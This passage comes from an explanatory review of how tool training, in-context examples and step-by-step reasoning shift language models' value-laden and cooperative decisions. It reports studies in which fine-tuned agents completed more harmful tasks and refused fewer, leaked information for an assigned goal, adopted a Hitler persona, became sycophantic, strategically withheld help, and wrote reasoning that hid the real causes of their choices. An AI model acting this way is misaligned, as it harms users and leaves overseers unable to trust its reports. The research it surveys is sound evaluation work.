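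In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, including OpenAI's Operator and one built on Claude Opus 4, on 14 tasks using copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and housing websites. In some runs, the prompt included one of 12 user values or preferences, such as tradition, frugality or vegan products. In others, it included none. The researchers analysed the 427 runs that reached the final page.

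The user's stated value usually influenced the agent's choice. For a user who cared about universalism, for example, agents tended to buy organic milk. But features of the website could override the user's value. Agents shopping for a frugal user consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. For a user who valued tradition, some agents wrote that they would look for a family-owned café, but in the same run they filtered by star rating and took the first result.

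Searches were also shorter in tasks with promotional badges. In tasks with a stated value, the GPT-4o agent averaged 5.9 steps without badges and 2.6 with them. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so the comparison is between different tasks, but the difference remained after Gebreegziabher and colleagues adjusted for task type.

They also found that runs faithful to the user's value took about 1.8 more steps than runs that went against it. They call this a medium-to-large effect, with faithfulness explaining 13% of the variation in steps, but their reported test statistic implies only about 3%. Longer searches are therefore a poor sign that an agent is respecting the user's values.

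When the prompt specified no value, agents favoured cheap and highly rated products. On average, the headphones they chose were at the 9th percentile of price, the milk at the 28th and the shoes at the 42nd. Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret these choices as frugality and conformity, but they could equally reflect a cautious guess about what an unknown user would want. The study had no condition without tools, so a model that only gives shopping advice might have the same preference.

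### Models trained further to use tools

Many agents run on models that developers have trained further on examples of tool use. This training changes the weights, so an agent can behave differently from the original model even when its tools are removed.

Separating the two effects takes four conditions. The amounts below are invented averages for Chen's share.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
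| Original model | €2,700 | €2,600 |
| Further-trained model | €2,500 | €2,200 |

The figure is €500 lower for the further-trained model with tools than for the original model without them. Tools alone lower the original model's figure by €100, and further training alone lowers it by €200. The remaining €200 is an interaction, which appears only when the further-trained model also has tools. For the further-trained model, the right bare model is the same model without tools, so the value shift is €300. A researcher who compared it only with the original model without tools would wrongly attribute the whole €500 drop to tools.

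Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on ordinary examples of browsing the web or writing code, without any harmful tasks. They measured the effect by running the same tasks with the weights from before and after training. The table gives the results.

| Model and task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
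|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but not always because it had become more willing. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused about 83% of the harmful web tasks, which suggests that it mostly tried and failed. After training, that share fell to about 30% and Qwen's refusals rose, so the increase in completed harmful tasks looks more like greater skill than weaker values. Llama and Gemini are better evidence of a change in willingness, because their refusals fell sharply. The three open models also refused fewer harmful tasks after training on code.

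Training by reward can have a similar effect. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that using rewards to teach models to search can weaken the safety behaviour they learned earlier.

The choice of training examples also seems to matter. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3.3 70B in a scenario where an agent with an assigned political goal can leak information. The original model leaked information in 4.6% of runs. The rate was 7.3% after training on ToolACE, an existing set of tool-use examples, 15.5% after training on harmless examples that the researchers generated, and about 24% after training on adversarial examples. Filtering the adversarial dataset made no meaningful difference.

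These rates come from a single leaking scenario, and the researchers expect the effect to appear only in specific settings. Still, the difference between 7.3% and 15.5% is a reason not to treat "trained to use tools" as one condition, since both sets of examples were meant to teach ordinary tool use.

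## How examples in the prompt change values

Instead of adding documents or tools, the company that built the bonus assistant could show it how managers divided earlier bonuses. Suppose it puts these three cases in the prompt:

1. €3,000 for Dana and Emil. Dana beat her sales target, and Emil was caring for his dying father. Decision: Dana €1,000, Emil €2,000. We look after our own.
2. €6,000 for Farah and Goran. Farah brought in two clients, and Goran was recovering from surgery. Decision: Farah €2,000, Goran €4,000. We look after our own.
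3. €4,500 for Hana and Igor. Hana trained five new colleagues, and Igor's house had flooded. Decision: Hana €1,500, Igor €3,000. We look after our own.

The model might learn only the answer format from the three cases (names, amounts and a short closing sentence). It might learn a surface preference, such as giving more to the person named last. It might take on a role, perhaps that of a fatherly boss, and keep it when answering questions on other subjects. Or it might adopt a general priority that people in difficulty should get more. All four readings fit all three cases.

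We can't tell these explanations apart from the manager's request, because Chen is both the last person named and the one who was ill. If the manager names Chen first, a model with the surface preference for the last person named will give the most to someone else, while a model with the general priority will still favour Chen. A model that has learned only the format will divide the money as it does without examples. A model playing the fatherly boss would also favour Chen, so we need questions about something other than bonuses to tell a role from a priority.

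More examples help only if they rule out some of the possible interpretations of the rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this with simple pairs, such as a country and a sport, where the model had to complete the pair for a new country. The examples came either from a pool that left the rule ambiguous or from one that identified it. On the same test items, models were more accurate with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

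### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow a value or a surface feature when the examples fit both. Each prompt listed an imaginary user's choices between two AI agents. In one case, the user was choosing legal software and always chose an agent that avoided harm and gave frequent updates over one that corrected past mistakes and gave few updates.

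The test question then swapped the surface features. One agent avoided harm but gave few updates, and the other corrected mistakes and gave frequent updates. The model had to predict the user's choice. The deep value generalization rate is

rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

A model that always follows the value scores 1, a model that always follows the surface feature scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

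The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and fidelity, and five come from Schwartz's theory. It also uses 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address, that people rated as shallow, with neither side clearly better. Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 combinations of values, features and fields of work, and wrote ten test questions for each. They asked every question with three different numbers of examples, which makes 12,000 questions per model.

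In a smaller follow-up, they either told the models to follow the user's underlying values or asked for a 50-word rationale before the answer.

| Model | Rate | Told to follow values | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
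| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

All nine models scored below chance. The average score was 0.30, so they followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. The number of examples made almost no difference, with scores of 0.31 for four examples and 0.30 for 20 or 40. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. The value the user preferred mattered more. Scores were 0.51 for tradition, 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement.

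The examples support both readings equally, and a user may simply like frequent updates, so a score below 0.5 doesn't mean that the models were wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. They didn't have people do the main task, so we don't know whether people would score above 0.30. As with the retrieved survey summaries, the models were predicting someone else's choice, which doesn't show what they would choose themselves.

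The result is still a reason for caution when using examples to instil a value. If the person in difficulty is always named last, the bonus assistant may learn no more about hardship from 40 cases than from four. The company should vary the order, wording and tone of the cases so that only the priority given to hardship stays the same across them.

A prompt with examples should probably also state which value takes priority. When told which value a user preferred, models picked the matching option in 95% of trials and people did so in 91%. Those trials had no examples favoring a different value, so they show that models can recognize a named value, but not that naming it would override a misleading pattern in the examples.

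Less misleading examples may also fail to help. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) studied choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Giving models 20 of one person's choices barely helped them predict that person's other choices. Simple statistical methods did well with the same 20, so the examples contained useful information that the models mostly didn't use. Training models on a small number of human decisions, however, often brought their choices closer to people's.

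### Effects on unrelated questions

Examples can also change far more than their author intended. In a February 2026 post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into Llama 3.3 70B's prompt as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on other questions fell from about 92 to about 53. Copying can't easily explain this, because the facts never named him and had nothing to do with those questions.

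In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) repeated the procedure with the same model and 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. They then asked the model for details such as its name, birthplace and occupation. With up to four facts, the model almost never answered in character. It did so in 10% of cases with six facts, 25% with ten and 50% with 32. With 32 facts, the rate was 80 to 100% for more famous characters and zero for some obscure ones. This suggests that the examples draw on what training already encoded in the model about the character.

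To see whether the model also took on the character's beliefs, Sturgeon and colleagues used a statistical readout of its internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. They compared false claims the character would have believed with false claims the character would have rejected. With 32 facts in the prompt, the scores of both kinds fell, moving further from "true", but the scores of the claims the character would have believed fell by 0.88 less. The researchers conclude that this sort of role-play is shallow.

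In control runs, neutral encyclopedia facts in the same format produced a difference of 0.33, and facts about the other characters produced 0.67. So much of the 0.88 came from having any biography in the prompt. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography had a positive effect. These controls apply only to the internal readout, so they don't show how often neutral facts would make a model answer in character.

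Openly malicious examples have broad effects too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, gave four models eight questions with malicious answers, followed by about 2,000 varied chat requests. A judge rated the replies from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). The average score was 17 with the eight examples, 50 with a direct instruction to be evil, and 28 for versions trained on insecure code.

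The trained versions gave harmful replies more often when requests resembled the training data, while the model given the examples showed no such pattern. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training does something other than switch the model to an evil character. But they measured resemblance to the insecure code, not to the eight examples, so the result doesn't show how far the examples' effect extends beyond their own subject. They also didn't test a neutral set of examples for comparison.

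Kaplan's 100 harmful medical answers, by contrast, had no measurable effect on his model's choices, though the model's suspicion that it was being tested could have hidden an effect. Together, these experiments are better evidence that a model adopts a role than that its priorities change lastingly. A role can still affect people, since an assistant answering as a ruthless boss may divide a bonus as such a boss would.

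### Pretrained and instruction-trained models

Early research on examples in prompts dates from 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. A pretrained model like GPT-3 does not answer requests by default, but a few solved examples in the prompt make it likely to continue with an answer. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, this ability first appeared in models with around 100 billion weights and has since appeared in smaller ones. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, which found that models relied mostly on the format of the examples and the range of possible answers, and less on which answer went with which question.

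Instruction-trained models need examples less because they already answer requests. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 of these models with no examples and with three, on a simple task with a fixed set of acceptable answers. Twelve gave more acceptable answers with examples, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the Qwen family, the versions with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion weights improved, while those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion didn't.

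An instruction-trained model can divide the bonus without examples, so its score without them is a usable baseline. A pretrained model may not divide the bonus at all without examples. The first example would then appear to create a value when it had only made the model answer, so a neutral set of examples is a better baseline for a pretrained model.

### A test for social decisions

A researcher can find out what a model takes from examples by varying their number and content. The prompt contains either no examples or 1, 4 or 16 examples from one of three sets, which makes 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 conditions. The generous and selfish sets contain the same decisions about dividing money and differ only in the choice made. The neutral set has the same format and length but involves no people, as in dividing paper between two printers.

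The neutral set is necessary because irrelevant text can change moral judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) reports shifts of over 30% from emotional images and stories that had no bearing on the question. The generous and selfish sets should also have the same flat tone, because if the generous examples sound warmer, their tone could produce the whole effect. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotions made models judge actions as more acceptable and negative emotions made them judge actions as less acceptable, which reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments.

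Using both the generous and the selfish set can reveal effects that using only one would miss. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tried to push models' moral choices in opposite directions and found that some influences were stronger in one direction than the other, and that some backfired. If both sets make a model more generous than the neutral set does, the model isn't simply following the examples.

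The choice and order of examples also need to vary. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) prepared ten selections for each number of examples, used the same ten for every question, and balanced the answers where possible. For social decisions, the researcher can prepare ten selections, shuffle the examples in each, and label the chosen option A as often as B when the number of examples is even. With ten draws per scenario in each condition, each using a different selection, 80 scenarios and ten conditions require 8,000 answers.

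Half of the scenarios should be about dividing money, and half should come from another social domain, such as weekend shifts or credit for joint work. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design, but instead of giving the model examples, the researchers directly changed its internal activity, using a change derived from the dictator game. The change also affected a trust game, where it raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the available money. Reversing the change lowered the average to 2.8%. The researchers also applied the change to number puzzles with no social content. The test with examples should include such puzzles too, to check whether generous examples merely make the model write larger numbers.

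Every prompt should explain that the examples only show the answer format and that the model should make its own decision. Otherwise the model may treat the bonuses in the examples as company policy.

The table shows what each reading predicts with 16 examples. The figures are invented. Each is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of generous choices with the generous set and the share with the selfish set. The surface feature is that the chosen person always comes last.

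| Test items | Format copying | Surface preference | Role adoption | Broader shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, same surface feature | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Money, surface feature reversed | 0 | −40 | 40 | 40 |
| Weekend shifts, no surface feature | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Weekend shifts, told to drop any role | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The last row is the least reliable, because a model told to drop its role might ignore the examples altogether. Questions like those Sturgeon and colleagues asked can help distinguish a role from a broader change. If the model gives itself a name and an occupation, or if its opinions on unrelated subjects change too, it has probably taken on a role. If it still answers as an ordinary assistant but divides work shifts more selfishly, a broader change is more likely, and the switching point in the donation example can then measure its size.

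The number of examples needed to change the model's answers also helps distinguish format copying from adopting a role. Format copying should appear after one example and be the same for all three sets. The model may adopt a role suddenly, as it did in Berczi and colleagues' experiment, where it identified as Hitler half of the time after about six facts. An average over many selections would hide such a jump if it came at a different point in each, so the researcher should plot every selection separately. If the change falls between four and 16 examples, the researcher should add a condition with eight.

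## How step-by-step reasoning changes social decisions

A model writes its own reasoning, whereas documents, tool results and examples come from outside. When reasoning changes a model's decision, nobody has supplied a new fact or argument that could explain the change. Concern about this effect goes back to 2022, when Shaikh and colleagues reported that the instruction "Let's think step by step" made GPT-3 models more likely to give biased or harmful answers. Most later research uses economic games, and its best-known finding is that reasoning makes models less cooperative. How well the evidence supports that finding depends on which models the researchers compared.

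### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest way to add reasoning is to ask for it in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but the prompt may also change the answer format or suggest what to think about.

Users can turn reasoning on or off in some models. The weights are probably the same either way, but outsiders can't check this, and the setting may also add hidden instructions or change the token limit.

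Many studies instead compare two different models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before it answers, which changed its weights. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that reasoning models also differ from older ones in size, training data and safety training. Any of these differences could make a model more or less cooperative.

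### Spontaneous giving and calculated greed

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested the effect of a prompt. GPT-4o played one round of the four-player public goods game described earlier, but each player had 100 points and had to contribute all or none of them.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60% with five or six reasoning steps and was 33% with 15 steps. In another version, telling GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again reduced contributions by 57.7%.

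Li and Shirado took their title from research by Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster contributed more. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret that result.

They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in four families. The table shows the average share of points each model gave away in the dictator game and the number of trials out of 100 in which it cooperated in the other two games.

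| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but for Claude it hardly fell in the last two games. Claude is also the only family here in which reasoning is a setting on one model. Turning it on did reduce Claude's gifts in the dictator game by about a fifth. The experiment with prompts shows that reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation even when a model's weights stay the same, but the difference between GPT-4o and o1 may not come entirely from reasoning.

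DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, but it gave away almost half its points in the dictator game. This is odd for a selfish model, because points given to the partner are doubled in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game. V3 may have predicted that its partner wouldn't cooperate, or it may have repeated the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma.

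Greed explains the results of the punishment games less well. A purely selfish player never pays to punish anyone and accepts any offer above zero. o1 moved in that direction, paying to punish someone who had taken points from a third player in 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1 punished in all 100 trials, compared with 95 for V3, and its minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game was 21.9 points, compared with 10.0 for V3. Claude also punished more in these two games with extended thinking. Punishment fell in all four families when the model itself was the victim.

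### Earnings over ten rounds

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling the models how long it would last. They ran 100 games for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups with only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups with only o1 earned 740.

These figures mostly reflect how often the players contributed. Each contribution takes 100 points from one player and returns 200 to the group, a net gain of 100. With four players and ten rounds, the largest possible gain is 4,000 points. Earnings of 3,932 and 740 therefore match contribution rates of about 98% and 19%, close to the rates in the single-round game.

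In mixed groups of two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% at the start of the game to below 50% at the end. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, while o1 contributed more. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

### Other explanations for the drop

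All 100 trials in each condition used the same wording, so they provide little evidence about other public goods games, and even less about social decisions in general. The difference between 96% and 33% is far too large to be chance, but it could be much smaller with a different story or payoff.

The content of the reasoning may also have made GPT-4o more selfish. The model broke the decision into steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which the game's instructions didn't require. If such steps were common, the experiment partly measured the effect of a selfish instruction the model had written for itself. That effect still matters in practice, since people who ask for reasoning will get whatever steps the model generates. But the experiment doesn't show that careful thought about the game leads to selfishness, because a plan whose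 last step was to check the effect on the group might have had the opposite result.

The reasoning condition also required a structured format with a list of steps and a conclusion, while the direct condition used plain text. In the reflection condition, asking GPT-4o to respond again could imply that its first answer was wrong. A control that asked it to respond again without reflecting would show how much of the drop comes from the repeated request.

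Another possible explanation is position lock, where a model picks the same option letter regardless of what the options are. The cooperative or punishing choice was always option A, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A in 396 of 400 trials across the four games with two options. It may have been generous to partners and strict with wrongdoers, or it may have just repeated the letter A. If it was repeating the letter, much of its apparent loss of cooperation happened because reasoning made its answers depend on the options. GPT-4o wasn't locked on A in every game, since it chose A in only 13 of 100 trials when it could punish a partner who had given it nothing.

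A later experiment adds to the doubt about Gemini. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, randomised the option labels and their order. Under these conditions, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 12.8% of first rounds, although the games lasted ten rounds and were of more kinds.

### A choice of institutions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions grew by a factor of 1.6, and its members shared the total equally.

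In the group with sanctions, each member had another 20 tokens and could spend one to reward another member with one token or to punish them by taking away three. The group without sanctions had neither option. If nobody spent tokens on sanctions, each of the seven agents would end the round with 52 tokens if all contributed everything, or 40 if all contributed nothing.

The table counts a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

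| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
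| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |

In the experiment this one is based on, people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. They used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used more rewards than punishments.

Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model, but the reasoning models were also separate models, all from OpenAI. Every agent had to justify its decisions in writing, so even the "non-reasoning" models produced some reasoning. The experiment therefore compares differently trained models more than it isolates the effect of reasoning.

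The three versions of o3-mini come closest to a fair comparison, because they differ only in the effort setting. Their mean contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. High effort also moved contributions toward both extremes. Free-riding increased, but 66% of contributions were 15 tokens or more, compared with none at low effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high effort and one with o1-preview, while the other results come from five runs each. Each run counts as only one observation, so the high-effort result could easily be unusual.

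They also tested Llama and o1-mini with different payoffs and with a story in place of the game. Llama still sustained cooperation and o1-mini still defected, so the gap between these two models is fairly robust, though its cause is unclear. The setting can still matter a lot. DeepSeek-V3 contributed steadily here but in only 23 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's game.

### Newer models

Affonso's experiment included 25 models and ten kinds of cooperation game, such as public goods games and variants of the prisoner's dilemma. Three of the comparisons bear on reasoning:

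| Comparison | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking setting | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking setting | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The thinking setting made almost no difference, and R1 was more cooperative than V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. R1 mainly differed in how it treated partners who had just defected. It cooperated with them 22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3. After a partner had cooperated, R1 was slightly less cooperative than V3.

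The thinking setting may have made little difference because models without it also wrote some visible text before choosing. If that text contained enough reasoning, private reasoning would add little. Results varied much more between models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so whether a model reasons is a poor guide to how cooperative it is.

de Melo and colleagues tested whether models understood the game, which helps to separate values from mistakes. They compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. As a check, the models played a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the reasoning models always did. Someone who defects in this game loses points and also costs their partner points, so the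 older models' choices can't have come from greed. When one of those models cooperates or defects in a prisoner's dilemma, misunderstanding may be part of the reason there too.

In the main experiment, each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. The reasoning models cooperated about 54% of the time overall, but 91.2% with a generous partner and 17.7% with an exploitative one. They also behaved differently from one another in the last round, when a generous partner could no longer retaliate. Claude 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

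These models differ from the older ones in much more than reasoning. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the reasoning models' thinking budgets, those models still did better than the previous generation. The new models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones had to do so only in a separate set of runs.

Reasoning can also lead a self-interested player to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that eight of nine models defected almost every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. But when the prompt included how similar the other player was to the model, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. They switched at a similarity between 60% and 80%.

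The arithmetic behind such a switch is simple. Take the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (5 or 3 each for matching choices, 7 and 1 if only one player defects). If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 5s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 4s

defect: 3s + 7(1 − s) = 7 − 4s

Cooperating gives a higher payoff when s is above 0.75, even for an agent that gives no weight to others. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, more reasoning effort brought the language models' choices closer to a formal model's predictions. An increase in cooperation after reasoning is therefore weak evidence of concern for others, just as a decrease is weak evidence of greed.

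A long history of play can have a similar effect to reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models could see. In one game, without explicit reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87.0% of the time with no history and 25.3% with 80 rounds, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost 100% of the time regardless of history length. Removing explicit reasoning also made results in some games vary more from run to run. Researchers who compare models with and without reasoning in repeated games should therefore give both the same history and use enough runs to tell a shift from noise.

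### Kindness, honesty and advice

The bonus assistant has no points of its own to keep, so a finding about greed doesn't apply directly to it. Experiments on conversation are closer to what it does.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines the conflict between being informative and being kind. In one scenario, someone asks what a friend thought of their cake. The model is given the friend's rating of the cake, out of five stars, and picks one of eight things the friend might say. People who want to be both kind and informative tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing" (Murthy and Qian, 2025, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*).

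To turn these choices into measurements, Murthy and colleagues used a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U is the total value of a remark to the speaker. U_inf is high if the remark tells the listener the truth, U_soc if it makes them feel good, and U_pre if it makes the speaker appear to have the intended balance of honesty and kindness. φ is that intended balance, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). The weights ω are how much each goal matters. The researchers then looked for the values of ω and φ that best explained each model's choices.

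φ was 0.23 higher with low reasoning effort than without reasoning, and 0.21 higher with medium effort. Both increases are larger than the 0.12 difference between people told to be informative (0.49) and people told to be kind (0.37). But most of the comparisons with no reasoning were between different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Low and medium effort were settings on the same model, and the difference between them could be chance. The Gemini models showed no significant difference in any of the three weights.

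A more informative answer isn't necessarily less considerate, since a baker may need to know that the cake is bad. The result is clearer evidence of a change in style or priorities than in concern for others.

Murthy and colleagues also told the models to make the listener feel good instead of giving informative feedback. All three families became more sycophantic, putting pleasing the listener ahead of the truth, with the sharpest change between no reasoning and low reasoning effort. So reasoning may strengthen whichever goal the prompt sets, which could explain why it seems to make models blunter in one study and more flattering under a different instruction.

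*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tests whether reasoning brings a model's advice closer to its stated values. Each model rated Schwartz's values for a scenario, then gave advice twice, once directly and once after four written reasoning steps. A judge model labelled the values in each reply. An alignment score from 0 to 1 measures how well those labels matched the ratings. Random labels would score about 0.3.

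| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Each model had the same weights in both conditions, and all four used the same 500 scenarios, so this comparison is much better controlled than most of those that use games. Reasoning widened the gap between stated values and advice in three models and narrowed it in Gemini. The three models that got worse lost between a quarter and a third of their advantage over random labels, though the changes look small.

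Power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Security and universalism carried over more often. This could mean that training discourages advice based on self-interest, or that good advice doesn't include every consideration.

This result calls for caution because the judge agreed with human labels only moderately well (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and may make different mistakes on replies that follow reasoning. The study also compared both replies with the same set of ratings. If reasoning would have changed the ratings too, a reply that no longer matched the original ratings might still match the new ones. Asking the model for its ratings again after the reasoning would test this.

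### Why written reasons are weak evidence

Models' written reasoning matched their choices in two studies, though it may not explain why they made them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify agents' justifications, and found that groups with growing cooperation used cooperative arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than groups that drifted towards defection. Affonso found that Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation for nine rounds, then switched to writing about defection in the tenth, when they defected.

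What the models write clearly correlates with what they choose, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the choices. A justification written after a choice can't have caused it, and reasoning written before a choice can influence it without mentioning everything else that did. Suppose the bonus assistant favours whoever the manager names first, and the manager names Amira first. The assistant could write three sentences about Amira's contract and give her the largest bonus without revealing that the order of the names affected its choice.

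*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found a gap between a model's reasoning and its choices by changing facts about the other party. One model clearly treated a partner associated with video games differently when assigning preferred tasks, but its reasoning didn't clearly attribute the choice to that association. For closed models, researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which revealed even less. The paper therefore recommends testing choices as well as reading the reasoning.

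Even frank statements can mislead about why a model performed badly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents worked on tasks in which they could help others without any disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, which the paper treats as evidence of deliberate withholding. GPT-4.1-mini rarely used such terms but still performed badly because it lacked the skill to do the task.

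To test whether a model's advice follows from its written reasoning, changing the reasoning is better than only reading it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, other models corrected either the reasoning or the final advice to match the stated values. Correcting the advice worked better. If the advice had followed directly from the reasoning, correcting the reasoning should have worked about as well.

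### Varying the instruction to reason

A researcher can test how reasoning changes social decisions by keeping the model fixed and changing only what it writes before it answers. This example uses invented figures for how often the model contributes in 80 public goods scenarios.

| Condition | What the model does before answering | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 80% |
| Restatement | Restates the rules | 74% |
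| Neutral | Thinks through the decision | 50% |
| Self-interested | Thinks through how each option affects itself | 35% |
| Other-regarding | Thinks through how each option affects the others | 84% |

The last four conditions should use the same format and about the same number of words. In every condition, the prompt should also tell the model that it is free to decide as it likes. Otherwise, the model may interpret an instruction to think about itself as an instruction to be selfish. The model's reasoning setting should be off, because a model that reasons privately would do so in the direct condition too.

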